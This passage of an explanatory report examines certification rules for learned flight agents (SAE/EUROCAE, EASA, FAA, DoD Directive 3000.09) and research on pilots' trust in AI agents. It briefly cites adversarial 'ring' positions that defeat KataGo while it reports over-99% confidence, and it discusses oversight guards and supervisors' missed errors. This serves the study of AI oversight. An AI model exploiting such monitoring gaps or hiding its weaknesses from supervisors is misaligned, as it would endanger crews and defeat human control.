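The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap. Its main document is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, according to its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

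The first version will cover only models trained by supervised learning and frozen before use, up to level C. The committee presents the level C cap as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The first version excludes a learned policy in sole control of an airliner, both because such a policy would be level A and because RL is outside the scope. A second version should cover RL. Before that, EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for RL, due on 30 June 2027.

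### EASA's two drafts

EASA has published one proposal for rules and one for guidance. The proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025 and cover AI that assists people or works with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, with RL to follow later. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A later proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

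The guidance is further ahead. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, which extends the paper to cover RL and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. The paper isn't binding, but it gives developers their first official indication of what they might have to show for an RL system in civil aviation.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
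| --- | --- | --- |
| ARP6983/ED-324, first version | Frozen supervised models, up to level C | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| EUROCAE's RL gap analysis | RL | Draft, due 30 June 2027 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Comments closed; responses pending in September 2026 |
| Concept Paper Issue 03 | Adds RL and advanced automation | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 |

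mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, explains its approach. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. Developers instead declare the conditions the system can handle, its operational design domain, and gather evidence that it works inside them. The domain stands in for the missing link between requirements and behaviour.

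That is reasonable for a camera that only has to recognise runways in daylight. It helps less against an opponent, because an agent can have serious weaknesses well inside its declared conditions. The ring positions that beat KataGo, for example, were all legal positions on an ordinary board.

For advanced automation, the draft describes an oversight system that is independent of the AI in both function and technology. Ramos Silva and Burke report that it would monitor the AI, constrain or override it, and alert the operator. This is close to a run-time guard, so the draft already includes a place for the most practical protection for learned agents. EASA would limit large general-purpose language models more tightly, allowing them only up to level D and only where they contribute to nothing worse than a slight degradation. Ramos Silva and Burke, whose own system lets language models command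 drones, conclude that no safety claim for an operational version could be based on the model itself.

Two other ideas in the draft favour early adopters. One is credit for a net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails, not how many accidents it prevents. mefby writes that under the draft, a system that clearly made flying safer could drop one assurance level, unless its failure would be catastrophic.

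The other is shadow operation, in which a system runs during real flights without controlling anything. This could produce a lot of evidence at little risk, but it suits a warning system better than an RL policy. Suppose the landing agent would descend from off to one side, while the human pilot climbs. Everything that follows results from the pilot's choice, so nobody learns whether the descent would have ended in a crash. Researchers who evaluate sepsis policies from hospital records face the same problem.

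EASA also treats approval as more than an engineering matter. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and advises regulators to ask whether that person could realistically perform their role when something goes wrong.

### The FAA's first agreed network

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked from individual cases instead of writing a framework first. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and starts with learned AI in low-risk roles. When existing methods don't fit a product, the FAA and the applicant agree on a special means of compliance in a document called an issue paper.

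Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such agreement, for a Collins product that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins documented the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA accepted a way to show compliance with these.

This shows that a neural network can get through the certification system, but it was about as easy a case as Collins could have picked. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The network's answers can also be checked against the algorithm it replaced, whereas nobody has an algorithm that gives the right move in a dogfight.

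EASA's early candidates for certification are similarly modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first to warn of a runway overrun and the next to detect other aircraft.

### How the X-62A and the Gripen flew

Learned agents had already flown the X-62A 21 times when Valpiani made his remark, so test flights didn't depend on the pathway he said was missing. Armed forces judge the airworthiness of their own aircraft. For a test, an authority approves a particular aircraft in a particular configuration and limits where and how it may fly. In Europe, a permit to fly similarly covers an aircraft that can fly safely under stated conditions but has no full certificate or no longer conforms to the one it has.

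The authority can take into account everything that protects the flight, including the safety pilots on both aircraft and the X-62A's safety trips. These protections allowed the agent to make mistakes without losing the aircraft, so nobody had to certify the agent itself as flight-critical.

In routine use, an uncrewed jet would have only its guard for protection. Conventional practice sometimes lets engineers develop one part of a system to level A and a second, independent part to a lower level. If the guard were the level A part, it could supply most of the safety evidence. EASA has been cautious about allowing this for AI, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it does not lower the required level just because a learned component is part of a larger system.

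Military authorities also have more freedom to accept risk. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, classifies hazards by severity and probability and requires more senior officials to decide whether to accept the worst ones.

### Directive 3000.09

An airworthiness authority decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly. A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers whether it may use weapons. The directive was issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation.

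Like the ICRC, the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it picks its own targets once activated. Such a weapon normally goes through two senior reviews:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving officials | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
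| Main concern | Whether the design and test plans can meet the directive | Whether testing, training, doctrine and legal review show that the weapon is ready |

Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including those that attack only human-selected targets and supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

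The directive applies to what a weapon does, regardless of how engineers built it, so a learned policy could fly a whole dogfight without requiring the senior reviews if a person chose each target. The uncrewed jets now in testing, whose operators authorise each shot, appear to be exempt. That would change if the Air Force let the jets choose new targets after jamming cut their links. The directive's 2012 version specifically barred uncrewed systems with human-selected targets from doing this.

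Some of the directive's technical requirements are hard for RL agents to meet. It requires testers to show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The X-62A and Centaur flights included human opponents, but neither programme has published a test in which opponents had months to study one frozen agent. The directive also requires new testing when a system's behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning. If an agent is updated every week, repeating the tests could take longer than the training.

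### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon has reduced its capacity to check independently whether weapons work. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would make that judgment. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services still run their own tests, but they have a stake in the results because they want the weapons.

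Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 pushed in the same direction. It listed testing and certification among the causes of slow fielding, and allowed officials to waive requirements that don't come from law. Some requirements do fit learned systems badly, so supporters of early fielding have reason to welcome this. But a waiver produces no new information about the agent. If the Air Force fields an agent sooner by testing it less, it will know less about the risk it is accepting.

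### Slow rules or missing evidence

The rules cause some of the delay. The standards committee has worked for seven years without publishing its main standard, which won't cover RL. Even a network that only suggests an altitude needed its own agreement with the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues give limited operational experience as one reason EASA won't initially accept learned components at levels A and B, but developers can't get much experience at those levels without approval.

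Better rules wouldn't supply the evidence that RL developers lack. Structural coverage is a poor measure for networks, but it is meant to guard against unintended behaviour, which researchers did find in KataGo. No fighter programme has published a long safety record for a single version of a learned agent or shown that one holds up against opponents who study it, and an authority would want to see both even if it were free to ignore DO-178C.

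Rules may not be the main obstacle to using learned policies. If they were, learned policies should appear first where the rules are loosest. Yet hand-written code still steers Ukraine's attack drones, which go to war without anything like civil certification. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a drone on a one-way attack has little need for tactics. Loon's balloons also suggest that rules aren't the main obstacle, since they flew under a learned policy in routine civil operation, where mistakes did little harm.

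The criticism that rules lag behind usable technology is therefore strongest for small, frozen networks that advise a pilot. For RL policies that fly the aircraft, the lack of evidence is a larger obstacle than the rules. The unfinished rules also make that evidence harder to gather, because a developer willing to pay for 300,000 hours of flying can't yet find out which hours an authority would count, which opponents the agent would have to face, or how many versions of the agent the hours could be spread across.

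## Do operators trust learning agents to the right degree?

An authority can approve an agent, but the pilot still decides during each flight when to rely on it. In 2004 Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a pilot can trust an agent and still be too busy to switch it on. Calibrated trust matches what the agent can actually do. Poor calibration causes losses in both directions:

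| | The agent would do well | The agent would do badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot relies on it | Good use | Over-reliance: the agent's error goes through |
| Pilot takes over | Under-reliance: the pilot does extra work and may do it worse | Good catch |

Lee and See give examples of losses from too much trust and from too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't notice that its navigation system had failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust also has to be specific to the task. An agent might be excellent in a turning fight but poor at finding an opponent, so a single level of trust would be wrong for at least one of these tasks.

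Both errors have killed people in air defence. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The crew that fired had about a minute to decide, and if it had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft. In early April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

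The US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) counts this as under-reliance because, by its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected the identification. The combat system did not use a learned policy.

### How DARPA's programme measured trust

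The ACE programme, which ran the X-62A dogfights, aimed to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust in combat autonomy, according to DARPA's *ACE*. If pilots already trust an agent too much, calibrating their trust means lowering it, which conflicts with the aim of increasing it.

The researchers divided the pilot's attention. An agent flew the dogfight while the pilot worked on a second task as mission commander, a set-up that Javorsek (2022) describes in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*. A pilot who trusts the agent should concentrate on the second task, while one who doesn't should keep checking the agent or take over. The teams recorded:

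- where the pilot looked, and how often that was at the agent's flying
- when the pilot took back control
- heart rate and other physical signs of workload
- performance on the second task
- the pilot's own ratings of trust

No single measure is enough. A pilot may stop checking the agent because of trust, or because the second task has become overwhelming.

Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, slides from the contractor SoarTech, uses three probabilities to define miscalibration. P_auto is the agent's chance of success, P_trust is the pilot's estimate of that chance, and P_man is the pilot's own chance. Then:

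over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose a pilot would win 60% of fights from a certain position and believes the agent would win 70%. If the agent would win only 40%, the pilot over-trusts it. If it would win 65%, the pilot's estimate is still too high, but letting the agent fly is the right choice.

Researchers can estimate P_trust by asking pilots or watching them, but P_auto is harder to estimate. SoarTech built a virtual-reality display that showed the agent's chance of winning within 30 seconds, and Taylor reports that this number was difficult to compute and useful only if it was reliable. The display also showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive, which pilots found useful. The agents reassessed the fight several times a second, so the display had to present the information more slowly for people to follow it.

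Other ACE researchers measured trust during live flights. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine pilots each monitor an agent while managing a mission. They identified possible real-time indicators of trust, but left it to future work to determine whether that trust was too high, too low or appropriate. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that guided pilots' attention during live combat manoeuvres, with agents that only appeared to be in control. Task performance and trust rose, and workload fell. Because the agents weren't really flying, the study can't establish whether they deserved the higher trust, and so whether the increase was an improvement.

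ACE's published results therefore show that researchers can measure signs of trust in a cockpit, but not how often pilots trusted the X-62A's agents too much or too little. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials withheld the agents' win–loss record on national security grounds, so outsiders can't work this out either.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. Recent experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether soldiers are prone to it, although critics often assume they are.

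Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

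The difference is large, but training may not be the cause. The cadets took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022. The cadets also did better on the practice task (77% correct against 52%), though the adjusted rates account for that.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust by a lot. They counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it, and judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included cases where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

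Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained (8.5% against 4.6%). Advice with that label was no more likely to be right in the experiment, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, but responding to such claims is sensible only if they are true.

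*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The team found no automation bias.

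In Australia, 81 officer cadets watched short clips through the sight of a simulated remote weapon and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried AI labels on people and objects, and some of those labels were wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found that the labels made no detectable difference. The cadets could see for themselves whether someone was holding a gun or a phone, but a pilot fighting beyond visual range often can't check.

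These experiments are good evidence that military personnel do not defer to just any machine, but they are weaker evidence about supervising a learned agent, because all of them were short and participants had no chance to get used to a system that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error every 100 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of them, so one gets through every 1,000 hours. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable but the supervisor becomes less watchful and catches only half, one gets through every 2,000 hours, so the tenfold improvement in the agent only halves the rate of uncaught errors.

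The experiments also tested responses to advice. A pilot supervising an agent that is already flying gets no prompt to reconsider, so they have to notice any mistake it makes. Kahn and colleagues say their design couldn't measure errors of omission, in which the supervisor fails to notice a mistake.

### What explanations do for users

Explaining an agent's choices might help people tell when it is wrong. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between participants' willingness to approve strikes recommended by the AI and those recommended by human officers. The researchers also report that participants evaluated the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. But willingness to approve a strike measures reliance, not accuracy. An explanation that made people equally willing to approve good and bad recommendations would close the gap too. Kahn and colleagues warn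 that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

Explanations also take time to read. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army aviators handled several tasks at once on a computer, with automation that could take over some of the work. One display showed what the automation was doing and why, and the other did not. The explanations increased workload, reduced the aviators' understanding of the situation and did not significantly increase trust. Letting aviators choose whether to hand over a task improved the calibration of their trust more than explaining the automation did. Vogl and colleagues recommend giving explanations on demand or only in selected phases of a flight. The tasks were far simpler than air combat, but a fighter pilot would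 have even less time to read explanations.

Telling people how well a system performs may change how much they say they trust it without changing how they use it. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, cite an experiment in which such feedback raised people's reported trust, but their reliance on the system didn't match it. Israelsen and Ahmed argue that designers should calibrate users' behaviour instead of their stated trust.

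A more promising approach is to show how likely the agent is to be right at each moment. Taylor cites an earlier experiment in which a continually updated display of a system's confidence produced better-calibrated trust than a single figure for its overall reliability. But it is difficult to get a confidence figure from a learned policy that stays accurate against an adversary. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of each game it lost to the ring attack. A pilot who saw a figure like that would have little reason to intervene.

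### The limits of a person on the loop

A person "in the loop" approves each action, while a person "on the loop" monitors the agent and can override it. Javorsek argues that developers of self-driving cars use human supervision to gather experience safely, and that air forces should do the same in whole squadrons of crewed aircraft. He notes that proving a self-driving car at least as trustworthy as a human driver would take 275 million miles of driving, while combat autonomy had "very few" flight hours in 2022.

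His proposed measure of progress is hours per disengagement, the average time between takeovers. It is easy to record, but it rises both when the agent gets better and when the supervisor stops paying attention. Testers would also need to record the errors that supervisors missed.

The supervisor also needs time to act. In the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes, a safety pilot may have had only about a second to notice a wrong turn, decide it was wrong and take control. An automatic guard is much better suited to intervening that quickly. Beyond visual range, the supervisor may have minutes to act, but the error is harder to recognise because a poor approach can look reasonable until the missile has been launched.

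Supervision gets harder still when one pilot directs several aircraft. Suppose each uncrewed aircraft needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more would then need help at once 1.4% of the time in a group of four, and 8.6% of the time in a group of ten. But aircraft that share a policy could all need help at once if they encounter the same unexpected situation.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator, where each directed four drones against air defences. The drones' combined sensors scored each radar signal as a likely target or decoy. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.8 in missions where this advice was good throughout or only at first, and 2.4 where it was bad throughout or only at first. Scielzo and Lin, who work for the simulator company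 CAE, conclude that early accuracy anchored trust and that later changes made no significant difference. Whole-mission averages include the early ratings, so they may understate how much people adjusted. But if the conclusion is right, a pilot could keep relying on an agent after an enemy had found its weakness.

In another simulation, 13 fighter pilots each monitored four drones, and a faulty drone did not significantly reduce their trust, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. Maintaining trust is sensible if one drone has a broken sensor, but it would be a mistake if the fault lay in a policy that all four shared.

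Supervisors can also judge only what the system shows them. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap" in which software filters out the alternatives and gives a commander one "best" target. The commander can refuse that target but can't compare it with the ones the software filtered out.

Over time, supervisors may lose the skills they need to take over. Vogl and colleagues warn that heavy reliance on automation can erode pilots' flying skills, and Dobos and colleagues describe a similar concern about moral judgement. Neither experiment measured this loss, but the concern is reasonable because pilots will often have to take over from an agent in a difficult situation, with less recent practice. Regular manual flying would help, but it would use some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

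A person on the loop therefore makes early use safer when errors develop slowly, the person can see them, and the person has few aircraft to watch. Test flights can meet these conditions, especially with a safeguard against fast errors, but combat often won't.

### Is low trust a mistake?

Trusting a system too little is a mistake when it has a good record. A pilot who switched off Auto GCAS, the F-16's system for avoiding ground collisions, would lose a well-tested protection. The Israeli results may show a milder form of this mistake, if participants trusted the information less only because it came from an AI.

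There is too little public data on learned combat agents to conclude that pilots who doubt them are biased. If Centaur's even score against a human pilot came from ten engagements, for example, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. That score would not be enough to determine whether a pilot who would win 60% of the same fights should hand over control.

Practice with an agent would help pilots judge it, as long as they also saw it fail. If they see only successful demonstrations, their trust may just reflect which demonstrations the developer chose. Pilots may also carry over their trust in one version to a retrained version that behaves differently. Air forces that want pilots to rely on these agents could start by giving the pilots each version's record, including losses, for each type of situation.
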